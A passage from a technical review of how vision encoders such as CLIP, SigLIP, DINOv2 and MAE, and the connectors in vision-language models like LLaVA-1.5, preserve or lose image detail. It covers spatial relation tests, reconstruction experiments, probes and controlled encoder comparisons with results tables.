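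A language model can't get both photos in a pair right just by knowing where people usually put mugs, because both photos come with the same captions to choose from, but the correct one differs. LLaVA-1.5 must therefore have received the mug's position from the frozen encoder. It was less accurate on other relations, getting 52.4 percent of pairs right for "on" versus "under" and 52.9 percent for "in front of" versus "behind". CLIP scored 23.3 and 7.8 percent.

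LLaVA-1.5 also does better than CLIP on the kind of image pairs chosen to confuse CLIP. After Li and colleagues converted MMVP to caption matching, CLIP got 14.0 percent right and LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0 percent. On MMVP-VLM, the scores were 20.7 and 49.6 percent. So the patch tokens preserve at least some of the differences that CLIP's pooled embeddings seem to miss. LLaVA-1.5's 36.0 percent is nearly twice the 18.7 percent that Nguyen and colleagues measured, which suggests that the question format affects how much the model extracts.

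### What makes the difference

LLaVA-1.5 differs from CLIP in its training data, the tokens it uses, its text model and its training objective. Li and colleagues varied these one or two at a time.

| Model | Left-right pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| The same, with "left" and "right" swapped in extra wrong captions | 1.0% |
| CLIP with patch tokens, fine-tuned | 9.7% |
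| CLIP with patch tokens and rotary positions, fine-tuned | 22.3% |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 10.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with fewer trainable weights | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the class token as input | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as a contrastive encoder, question in the prompt | 95.1% |
| The same, without the question | 0.0% |

More suitable training data didn't help while the image encoder stayed frozen. Li and colleagues also unfroze the encoder in a test with SigLIP and saw no improvement. A stronger text encoder, built from a language model, made the best modified CLIP worse.

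LLaVA-1.5 dropped below chance when it received only the class token, without the patch tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the patch tokens hold the detailed information. The result doesn't prove that the class token lacks this information, because LLaVA-1.5 may have failed to extract it. The probes for attribute binding recovered spatially specific information from the pooled embedding, which CLIP computes from the class token.

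Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a contrastive encoder to test whether generating text is essential. They used the vector at the language model's last position as the embedding and fine-tuned the model with a contrastive loss. It still got 95.1 percent of pairs right by cosine similarity alone, so an encoder can keep spatial detail even when it outputs a single vector and is trained with a contrastive loss.

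Accuracy fell to zero when the prompt only asked the model to represent the image, without a question about position. Such a question lets the language model put the answer into the output vector. Without one, the vector has to serve any later comparison, as CLIP's pooled embedding does, and position apparently had too little influence on it. CLIP's image encoder never receives a question, so it can't adapt its pooled embedding to one.

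### Why patch tokens can hold more

The fixed order of patch tokens carries spatial information. If the tokens in the left half of the grid represent a mug and those in the right half a plate, a language model can infer the arrangement even if no single token encodes "left of". A pooled embedding has no grid, so its values have to encode the arrangement.

Simple averaging can't do this. Let m and p be the vectors for a mug and a plate, and let a and b be position vectors for left and right. If the encoder just adds position to content, the two arrangements have the same sum:

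(m + a) + (p + b) = (p + a) + (m + b).

The sum shows that there is a mug, a plate, something on the left and something on the right, but not which object is where. The encoder has to combine content and position so that swapping the objects changes the sum, for example by rotating each content vector by an angle that depends on its position. If m and p are the vectors for the mug and the plate, and Rₐ and R_b are the rotations for left and right, then Rₐm + R_b p generally differs from Rₐp + R_b m.

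The rotary positions in the table above are rotations of this kind. They more than doubled the score of the modified CLIP, whose image embedding at test time is an average over patch tokens. The modified model still scored below chance, so preserving positions was not enough to match them to captions. The unmodified CLIP's class token can contain binding because it comes from many nonlinear layers rather than a plain average.

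The training loss adds to the difference between patch tokens and the class token because it shapes patch tokens only indirectly. It doesn't directly penalize a patch token for keeping the exact shade or edge it started with, and matching most captions doesn't require copying that detail into the class token.

### The choice of layer

The features a VLM receives also depend on which encoder layer they come from. Later layers can't add information about the image, but they may make the existing information easier to use. A VLM's designer has to choose between earlier layers, where more detail is intact, and later layers, where the encoder has organized the content into objects and scenes.

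*VisualScratchpad* (2026) examines this progression in CLIP using sparse autoencoders. These networks break features down into many components, most of them inactive for any given image. The components mainly represented colours and simple patterns in early layers, objects in middle layers and whole scenes in late layers. Colour no longer dominates in the last layer, but it may still be present.

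LLaVA takes its patch tokens from just before CLIP's last layer, but a VLM can also combine several layers. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) found that a simple method of combining them performed well against two more elaborate designs. *DecQ* (2026) adds a small set of learned vectors that collect fine detail from an encoder's intermediate layers. A decoder then uses these vectors along with the final patch tokens to rebuild the image.

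### Rebuilding the image from its features

Reconstruction is a more general test than probes or questions, which cover only the properties a researcher thinks of. A decoder learns to turn a frozen encoder's features back into pixels. Anything it reproduces correctly for each image, beyond what it could have guessed, must have been in the features.

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used this method to compare SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which has nearly the same architecture and differs mainly in its additional training on captioning and purely visual tasks. For each encoder, they trained a decoder to reconstruct 115,000 COCO photos from the final patch tokens, minimizing the squared pixel error. They then encoded each original and its reconstruction with a separate model and used the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as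 the score.

SigLIP 2's reconstructions scored higher than SigLIP's at all four image resolutions. The differences were statistically significant, but with 1,000 images even a small difference can be. Higher resolutions generally gave better reconstructions. Among the other encoders tested, those trained on purely visual tasks also tended to score higher than CLIP-type models. SigLIP 2's extra visual tasks may not account for its whole advantage over SigLIP, because it also learned from captions in many languages, while SigLIP learned only from English ones.

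The scores measure whether a reconstruction preserves what contrastive encoders represent strongly, so they may miss the details that are most in doubt. One of the two scoring models was CLIP ViT-L/14, which Tong and colleagues also used to find CLIP-blind pairs. If a decoder turned one image of such a pair into the other, with the dog facing the wrong way, CLIP would still give the reconstruction a similarity above 0.95. The other scoring model was SigLIP 2, which might give higher scores to reconstructions from its own family's features.

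For more specific evidence, Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels in 1,024 photos and looked for one matrix Q that turns the patch tokens of each original into those of the swapped version. They required Q to preserve lengths and, because swapping twice restores the photo, to satisfy QQ = I. When they applied Q to the tokens of new photos and decoded the result, the images looked almost the same as reconstructions made after swapping the channels in the photos themselves.

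This is good evidence that SigLIP 2's patch tokens contain actual colours. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photos, so it would have kept the sky blue if it were just filling in the usual colours. The result also shows that a simple linear operation can change colour at every position, even though a caption may not mention colour.

### Detail that the decoder supplies

A decoder can also produce detail that was never in the features. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained another matrix to turn the tokens of greyscale photos into those of colour photos. The decoded images had convincing colours for skin, grass and sky. A greyscale photo doesn't contain these colours, so they must come from regularities in the training photos. Its tokens would be the same for a green coat as for a red coat of the same brightness.

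The decoder's training loss affects how much detail it invents. Suppose the features don't determine whether a pixel is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. The guess that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Choosing black or white at random gives a sharper picture but raises the expected squared error to 0.5. If a decoder is trained on squared error, detail missing from the features therefore tends to show up as blur.

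Decoders for image generation are usually trained with an adversarial loss as well. A second network learns to tell reconstructions from real images, and the decoder learns to produce reconstructions that this network classifies as real. This penalizes blur and rewards plausible detail, whether or not it matches the original image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains such decoders on the patch tokens of frozen encoders, and *RAE-AR* (2026) uses the same method.

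| Encoder | Reconstruction distance (rFID) | ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

A lower rFID means better reconstructions. MAE is an image-only encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, and SD-VAE is a standard autoencoder for image generation. MAE's features gave the best reconstructions but the lowest probe accuracy of the three pretrained encoders, so the features that preserve the most about an image are not necessarily the easiest to classify from.

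Zheng and colleagues use these results to challenge the common view that encoders like SigLIP 2 discard low-level detail. The reconstructed images show that much of this detail survives, but rFID is weak evidence that any particular detail does. It compares the statistics of a set of reconstructions with those of the originals, and does not compare each image with its own original. A decoder that replaced every face with a different realistic face could still score well.

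The comparison with SD-VAE also favours the encoders. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, SigLIP 2 produces 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, the same as the number of pixel values. SD-VAE compresses the image to 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer.

The decoder can change the score more than the encoder does. With DINOv2's features held constant, a larger decoder improved rFID from 0.58 to 0.49. This improvement is more than twice the difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, so a fair comparison of encoders requires decoders of the same size and training.

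Another control is to keep the decoder fixed and change only its input. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) does this with register tokens, extra vectors that, like the class token, belong to no patch. Most image decoders discard them. Decoding four of them together with DINOv2's patch tokens reduced errors, including errors in the image's average colour. With the decoder fixed, the image's real registers gave the best results, followed by registers predicted for that image, and then by average registers or ones shuffled between images. The improvement must therefore come from information about the individual image.

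## What the connector preserves and loses

The language model in a VLM receives the image only through the connector, so it can't use any detail that the connector loses. Some connectors must lose information because their output is smaller than their input. Others have an output large enough to keep all of it, but may still make some of it harder for the language model to use.

### Connector types

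The simplest connector multiplies each patch token p by one learned matrix, e = Wp. In a 7B LLaVA model, this expands each token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. If no column of W is a weighted sum of the others, then (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀe gives back p exactly, so the connector loses nothing. Training can still make W shrink some directions of p so much that the language model barely responds to them.

LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector doesn't have to lose anything either. It computes e = W₂φ(W₁p), where φ is the nonlinear function GELU. GELU gives some different numbers the same output (both −0.5 and −1.05 become about −0.154), but two different patch tokens become indistinguishable at this step only if all 4,096 outputs match, which is very unlikely.

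Other connectors reduce the number of tokens to save computation. Three forms are common, according to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*:

- Average pooling replaces each group of neighbouring tokens with their average. This destroys information by construction, since 1 and 5 have the same average as 3 and 3.
- Attention pooling uses a fixed number of learned query vectors. Each output is a weighted sum over all patches, with more weight on patches that match the query.
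- Convolutional connectors mix neighbouring tokens using learned weights before averaging them, which can save some differences that plain averaging would erase.

Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean fewer numbers, because one token of 4,096 numbers could hold four tokens of 1,024. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports sizes that show which of three VLMs have a bottleneck.

| VLM | Connector | Patch tokens | Connector output |
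|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two layers | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 |
| Idefics2 | Attention pooling | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges four neighbours into one | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 |

The connector in Idefics2 outputs 40 percent as many numbers as it takes in, and the one in Qwen2.5-VL outputs 70 percent as many. A continuous function that shrinks its input like this must give some different inputs the same output. Those inputs may never occur in practice, though, since neighbouring patches often look alike.

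Lin and colleagues trained VLMs that differed only in their connector, using CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA-1.5's training recipe. Connectors that reduce the number of tokens did clearly worse at fine-grained tasks such as locating objects and reading text, but about as well at recognizing overall scene or style. Using 144 tokens instead of 64 helped only slightly, and simpler pooling methods generally did better than complex ones. Some of the worse results may therefore come from connectors being hard to train rather than from lost information.

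### One linear layer between frozen models

A linear layer can rotate and stretch features but do little else. If a language model can describe an image through such a layer, the encoder must already have arranged the content in a usable way. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning to compare three frozen encoders in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They connected each to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters that had learned only from text, and trained just the linear layer on captioned images.

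The three encoders were a CLIP model, NFRN50 and BEiT. NFRN50 had learned to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 labelled categories. BEiT had learned to predict the content of hidden image patches, without labels or captions. The caption score in the table, CIDEr, rewards informative words that also appear in human captions. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about images, with zero or four worked examples in the prompt.

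| Encoder | Trained on | Caption score (COCO) | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
| NFRN50 | Labels | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEiT | Images only | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50, untrained | Nothing | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |

BEiT's captions were far better than those from an untrained network, so the layer conveyed some of what was in the image. But with four examples, BEiT's features made GPT-J's answers worse than they were with no image, and even CLIP's features added only 3 points. With no examples, an untrained encoder added almost 5 points, so some of the gain in that setting doesn't come from the image's content.

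Merullo and colleagues also tested a version of BEiT that had been fine-tuned on labelled images. Its caption score on COCO was 51.0, more than double the original BEiT's and close to CLIP's. On a second caption dataset it scored 45.3, against CLIP's 43.9. The comparison between the two versions of BEiT is the cleanest in the study because they share an architecture and pass the same number of vectors to GPT-J. The three main encoders pass different numbers, with 2 for NFRN50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEiT. This difference may explain part of NFRN50's deficit, but not BEiT's.

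Training on captions seems to make features easier for a language model to use, but training on category labels can have much the same effect. Both kinds of training push the encoder to separate things that have different names.

BEiT's features apparently conveyed, for example, that an animal was small and furry, but not whether it was a squirrel or a rabbit. Merullo and colleagues generated captions for 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animals. The caption named the right animal for 59 percent of pictures with CLIP, 43 percent with NFRN50, 13 percent with BEiT and 0.4 percent with the untrained network. They then compared each animal with the one it was most often mistaken for, using a list of 85 properties such as stripes or claws. The two animals had 62 percent of the properties in common for BEiT, 68 percent for NFRN50 and 59 percent for CLIP.

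Linear probes on BEiT's features were also worse at fine-grained categories. This doesn't show whether the information is absent or just hard to extract, because a linear probe has the same limitations as a linear connector.

More recently, *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models. It used a three-layer connector to link CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 to three frozen language models and scored the captions from 1 to 10. CLIP and SigLIP averaged 6.8 and DINOv2 averaged 4.4, so the caption-trained encoders still had an advantage.

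They also compared the image vectors inside the language model with the vectors it computes for words in ordinary sentences. For most patches, at least one of the five closest words fitted the image, even when the image encoder was DINOv2. With CLIP, replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix lowered the share of such patches by only 0.2 percentage points, from 72.3 percent. The share fell by 34 points when they trained the connector only to tell whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. The image content that a connector makes readable as words therefore depends on the text it learns to help the language model write.

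### Aligning image-only encoders with text afterwards

If an image-only encoder already groups images by content, a small amount of training may be enough to attach names to the groups. In *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) froze an image-only encoder and a text encoder and trained a linear layer to match images with captions, using 2.2 million pairs. On COCO, the right match was among the first ten results 78.1 percent of the time for DINOv2 with a strong text encoder, and 80.1 percent of the time for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs.

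Encoders aligned better with text when their features already placed images of the same kind of thing close together. Alignment correlated at 0.99 with nearest-neighbour classification accuracy and at 0.85 with linear-probe accuracy. MAE aligned much worse than the other encoders, although its features had given the best image reconstructions in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. An encoder can therefore preserve much of an image in a form that is hard to connect to language.

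Replacing the linear layer with a nonlinear one, using the same 2.2 million pairs, raised DINOv2's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 33.2 to 45.4 percent, so the linear layer had missed category information that was in the features. With better captions, more data and a stronger text encoder, accuracy reached 73.4 percent, slightly above the 72.7 percent of a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. The aligned model also scored higher than CLIP on MMVP-VLM, the test built from CLIP-blind pairs, at 28.9 percent compared with 20.0 percent. But it recognized only 44.6 percent of car models, compared with CLIP's 89.6 percent, perhaps because its 23 million training pairs rarely named them.

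Alignment can't supply information that the encoder lacks. When Zhang and colleagues put the aligned DINOv2 into LLaVA-1.5, it beat the original DINOv2 on all seven benchmarks. But it scored only 46.5 percent on questions about printed text, compared with 54.2 percent for CLIP. They attribute the gap to DINOv2's weakness at reading text.

Later work confirms that aligning an image encoder with text after training is practical, using maps of different sizes. *DINOv3* (2025) keeps its image encoder frozen, adds two transformer layers and trains a new text encoder to match. *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025) freezes both DINOv2 and a language model and trains only light projection layers. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) links a BEiT encoder to CLIP's text encoder in under two minutes on one GPU. That method reuses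 weights from training on labelled images, so it doesn't test alignment for an encoder trained without labels.

### Changed neighbours are not lost information

Li and colleagues directly measured how connectors change image features. For each image, they found the k most similar images using the features from before the connector and then those from after it, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. On photos of 200 bird species, the average overlap was 40 percent for LLaVA, 39 percent for Idefics2 and 8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. On three sets of more varied images, it was around 50 percent for LLaVA and Idefics2 and roughly 10 percent for Qwen2.5-VL.

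A connector can change which image is nearest to another without losing any information. Suppose image A has features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 2), so B is closer to A than C is. If the connector multiplies the first coordinate by 3, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes the closer one. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 restores the original features exactly.

A connector can also lose information without changing which images are neighbours. For example, if camera tilt barely affects the distance between images, a connector could delete it and leave every list of neighbours the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that changed neighbours may reflect a different representation rather than lost information.

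The results of searches for bird photos illustrate this. Each search used one photo to look for others of the same species, and the score was the share of searches with at least one correct result in the first five.

| VLM | Neighbours kept | Right species in first five, before connector | After connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

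Qwen2.5-VL's connector replaced nearly all neighbours and more than doubled the success rate. It can't have added information about the birds, so it must have made existing information more prominent. The drops for LLaVA and Idefics2 could likewise mean that species became less prominent, not that it disappeared. (The paper's text puts LLaVA's drop at 41.4 percent, but the scores in its table imply 21 percent.)

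The same objection applies to a measure based on entropy. In *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) calculated how evenly the features spread over the available directions. The entropy was 4.84 before the connector, equivalent to an even spread over about 126 directions. It fell to 2.48 (about 12 directions) after a trained linear connector and 2.04 (about 8) after a trained two-layer one. Untrained versions of the same connectors barely changed the entropy, so training causes the concentration.

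Entropy can fall without any loss of information, so the drop in entropy doesn't establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the connector removes redundant information. Stretching the features along one direction lowers entropy, but a later layer can undo the stretch. Adding the same large vector to every token also lowers entropy, because their formula doesn't subtract the average first. Like the modality gap, this offset destroys no information.

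### Reconstructing the patch tokens

For a more direct test, Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each VLM to predict the original patch tokens from the connector's output. They used the squared error for each patch to estimate how much the connector had lost there. The average error on COCO was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

LLaVA's low error is good evidence that its connector preserves most of what varies between patch tokens. The high errors are harder to interpret. The team normalized the features, so always guessing the average token would give an error of about 1 if these figures are averages over all coordinates, as their size suggests. The network for Qwen2.5-VL did no better than that, even though the connector's output clearly contains information about the image, so its reconstruction probably failed for reasons other than lost information.

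The measured error also depends on the network used for reconstruction. Li and colleagues used a small three-layer network for LLaVA, while the other two VLMs needed large transformers to handle the change in the number of tokens. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset was 0.237, compared with 0.050 for the small network. The connector was the same, so the difference came entirely from the reconstruction. They say that their experiments can't fully separate reconstruction error from information lost in the connector.

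Comparisons within one VLM avoid some of this problem. Li and colleagues compared captions for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction error and the quarter with the highest.

| VLM | Caption score, lowest error | Caption score, highest error | Correlation over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 87.0 | 74.0 | −0.08 |
| Idefics2 | 66.1 | 40.8 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.6 | 12.5 | 0.00 |

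They also used a dataset of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photos, which marks the part of each photo that contains the answer. For LLaVA, higher error in the patches containing the answer was associated with more wrong answers, while higher error elsewhere was associated with slightly fewer. When asked for the fifth number in one photo, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. For Idefics2, higher error anywhere in the photo was associated with wrong answers, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relationship.

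The pattern for LLaVA is what one would expect if its connector sometimes damages the detail needed to answer a question. But the correlations are weak, and one of −0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how images rank. Small or blurry digits may also be hard to reconstruct and hard to read, without the poor reconstruction causing the misreading. To test whether the damage causes wrong answers, researchers would have to repair the damaged patches and check whether the answers improve.

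### Probing each stage separately

Probes before and after the connector can show whether a property remains easy to read out. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on both sides of LLaVA-13B's connector. Accuracy fell only from 71.97 to 70.83 percent on ImageNet, and by less than one point on two sets of small photos. This connector therefore preserves almost all the information about object categories that the probes can read, though object categories are also what CLIP represents most strongly.

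Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, extended this approach to more tasks and to the language model's output. They averaged the vectors at each stage and trained a linear probe on the result, then compared the probes with the VLM's written answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector output | Probe on language model output | Written answer |
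|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting up to four | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Relative position | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Scores drop by at most 5 points at the connector on any of these tasks. On dog breeds and birds, they drop by more than 50 points between the connector and the language model's output, so the connector isn't the main obstacle for these categories. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the joint training of connector and language model included too few examples, since only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's training data concerned dog breeds.

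The size of each drop doesn't measure how much information was lost at that stage, and *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns against adding up differences in probe accuracy as if they measured this loss. Accuracy can even rise across a connector, although a connector can't add information about the image. It rises here for counting, and with InstructBLIP, another VLM, it rose from 50.4 to 57.0 percent for relative position.

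For relative position, the pattern reverses, and the written answers are more accurate than the probes on earlier stages. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 26 percent for a language model without the image, so the patch tokens must contain information about position. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses much of the spatial arrangement, but the probes received only an average over all patches, which loses much of the layout. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of objects in charts, and the probes reached 100 percent accuracy on the vision encoders of all three VLMs tested.

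## Comparing vision encoders inside the same vision-language model

Researchers can also compare encoders by training VLMs that differ only in the encoder and scoring their answers to questions about images. This can test any visual property researchers can ask about, but a low score doesn't show whether the relevant visual detail was absent from the encoder's features, hard to read out or unused.

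### Four encoders on twelve benchmarks

For *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5's design and changed one part at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model and trained on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples. They skipped LLaVA's first stage, which trains only the connector, because the models did at least as well without it. The encoders stayed frozen in this comparison.

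The comparison covered CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos, all on images of 224 by 224 pixels. SigLIP's encoder had 400 million parameters, compared with about 300 million for each of the others.

| Benchmark | Task | ImageNet classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | General questions | 68.3 | 66.3 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| GQA | Spatial and multi-step questions | 56.8 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
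| VizWiz | Questions from blind people | 49.6 | 48.4 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| TextVQA | Reading text | 12.3 | 12.6 | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| RefCOCO | Locating a described object | 43.2 | 28.7 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
| RefCOCO+ | The same, by appearance only | 35.4 | 20.7 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| RefCOCOg | The same, with long descriptions | 36.1 | 24.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| OCID-Ref | The same, in clutter | 19.6 | 8.3 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
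| VSR | True or false spatial statements | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| TallyQA | Counting | 53.0 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 63.0 |
| POPE | Is an object present? | 82.1 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 50.0 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.4 |

Karamcheti and colleagues put all benchmarks on a common scale and found that CLIP and SigLIP did significantly better than the other two encoders (p = 7.11 × 10⁻⁸). They fixed the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the p-value mainly reflects how consistent the advantage is across benchmarks. It doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training with different random choices.

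DINOv2 did worst on all four localization tests, in which the VLM has to give the coordinates of a box around an object. This is surprising because DINOv2's patch tokens are trained directly, but the low scores don't show that its features lack positions. To locate "guy in white shirt", the VLM also has to recognize which patches show a guy and which show a white shirt. CLIP and SigLIP had already learned to match images with such words, while the VLM with DINOv2 had to learn the connection from its 665,000 training examples.

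On VSR, all four models scored exactly what they would have by always giving the more common answer. The encoder wasn't the cause, because with CLIP at a higher resolution, the score was still 51.5 percent with Vicuna 7B, but 63.7 percent with Llama-2 7B and 70.1 percent with a larger Vicuna.

Some differences come from how the image is prepared before it reaches the encoder. Raising SigLIP's input from 224 to 384 pixels a side improved its TextVQA score from 40.5 to 52.7 percent, a much larger gain than replacing CLIP with SigLIP produced. Cropping photos to a square instead of squeezing them into one lowered CLIP's RefCOCO score from 65.3 to 54.3 percent.

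### The same images with and without captions

Karamcheti and colleagues caution that CLIP and SigLIP may lead because of their web images rather than their captions. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in images by training CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes. Only CLIP received the captions. They used the original DINO, which lacks DINOv2's patch-level task.

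Linear probes on the two encoders were about equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 percent for DINO). CLIP was far better at recognizing car models (74.7 against 54.1 percent) and bird species (52.3 against 43.0 percent), but slightly worse at flower species (78.7 against 80.7 percent). Captions therefore help with some fine distinctions and not others, possibly because web captions name car models more often than flower species, though the study didn't count this.

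Liu and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested the resulting VLMs on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. They repeated the test with a newer language model, Qwen2.

| Encoder and language model | General questions | Reasoning | Documents and charts | Reading text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna 7B | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| DINO, Vicuna 7B | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
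| CLIP, Qwen2 7B | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| DINO, Qwen2 7B | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the only clear difference was in reading text, where CLIP led by 7.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that web captions often repeat words printed in the image. With Qwen2, CLIP's lead in reading text fell to 3.8 points, but it also led by 3.9 points on general questions. Both tests used the same encoders, so the apparent benefit of captions depends partly on the language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 may make better use of CLIP's features.

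Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because the team chose each model's best checkpoint using the same questions it reports scores on.

Training the encoder with SigLIP's loss instead of CLIP's lowered the average with Vicuna from 41.4 to 40.8 percent. A small difference is expected, since the two losses have the same ideal score up to a constant. Using a pretrained language model as CLIP's text encoder didn't raise the average either; it was 40.5 percent.

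### Image pairs on which the encoders disagree

To see what each encoder emphasizes, Liu and colleagues searched the training images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Images that only CLIP encoded alike tended to show the same kind of object or the same printed words in different styles. Images that only DINO encoded alike tended to share colours or a visual style. DINO's sensitivity to colour is notable because its standard training distorts the colours of images. Its embeddings also changed less than CLIP's when an object's orientation changed.

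Liu and colleagues also measured the average similarity between images within two small sets. Images of different letters and digits had an average similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO.

A constant offset can raise all of an encoder's similarities, so averages from two encoders aren't directly comparable. Such an offset can't explain why DINO's average was higher in one test and lower in the other. But the difference for patterns is only 0.019, which is weak evidence that DINO represents them better.

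As with the CLIP-blind pairs, a property that barely affects similarity may still be present in the embedding or in the patch tokens that LLaVA receives.

### Image-only training on two billion images

CLIP's advantage might change with more data and larger encoders. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and image-only encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images. They trained the image-only encoders, called Web-DINO, with DINOv2's method. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and tested the resulting VLM on 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and vision-centric tasks, which a model can solve from the image without world knowledge.

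CLIP's scores mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept rising. At 5 billion parameters and above, Web-DINO could exceed CLIP's average score. It did better than CLIP on vision-centric tasks and worse on text and charts. A Web-DINO with 7 billion parameters closed the gap on text and charts after four training passes over the images instead of one.

CLIP may have levelled off because, at some point, encoding more visual detail stops helping the model match images to captions. However, Fan and colleagues used the same training settings at every size, so the largest CLIP models may have needed different ones.

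Web-DINO may have learned to read from the text that appears in many web images. To test this, a small VLM was used to select either all images containing text (50.3 percent of the data) or only those showing charts, tables or documents (1.3 percent). Encoders with 2 billion parameters were then trained on each selection, with 2 billion images per training run, including repeats.

| Encoder and training images | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
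|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO, all | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

When trained on the same images, the encoder that also had captions scored 9.3 points higher on text and charts, consistent with what Liu and colleagues found on a smaller scale. But an encoder trained without captions scored even higher when its images were filtered so that most contained something to read. Captions therefore make reading easier to learn but aren't necessary. The last row doesn't show that image-only training is better for reading, because the study didn't train CLIP on the filtered images. The image-only training also involved some language, since a VLM selected the images.

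The training method matters even among image-only encoders. Fan and colleagues trained MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, on the same web images as Web-DINO. MAE did better than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size they tested, but worse in the other categories.

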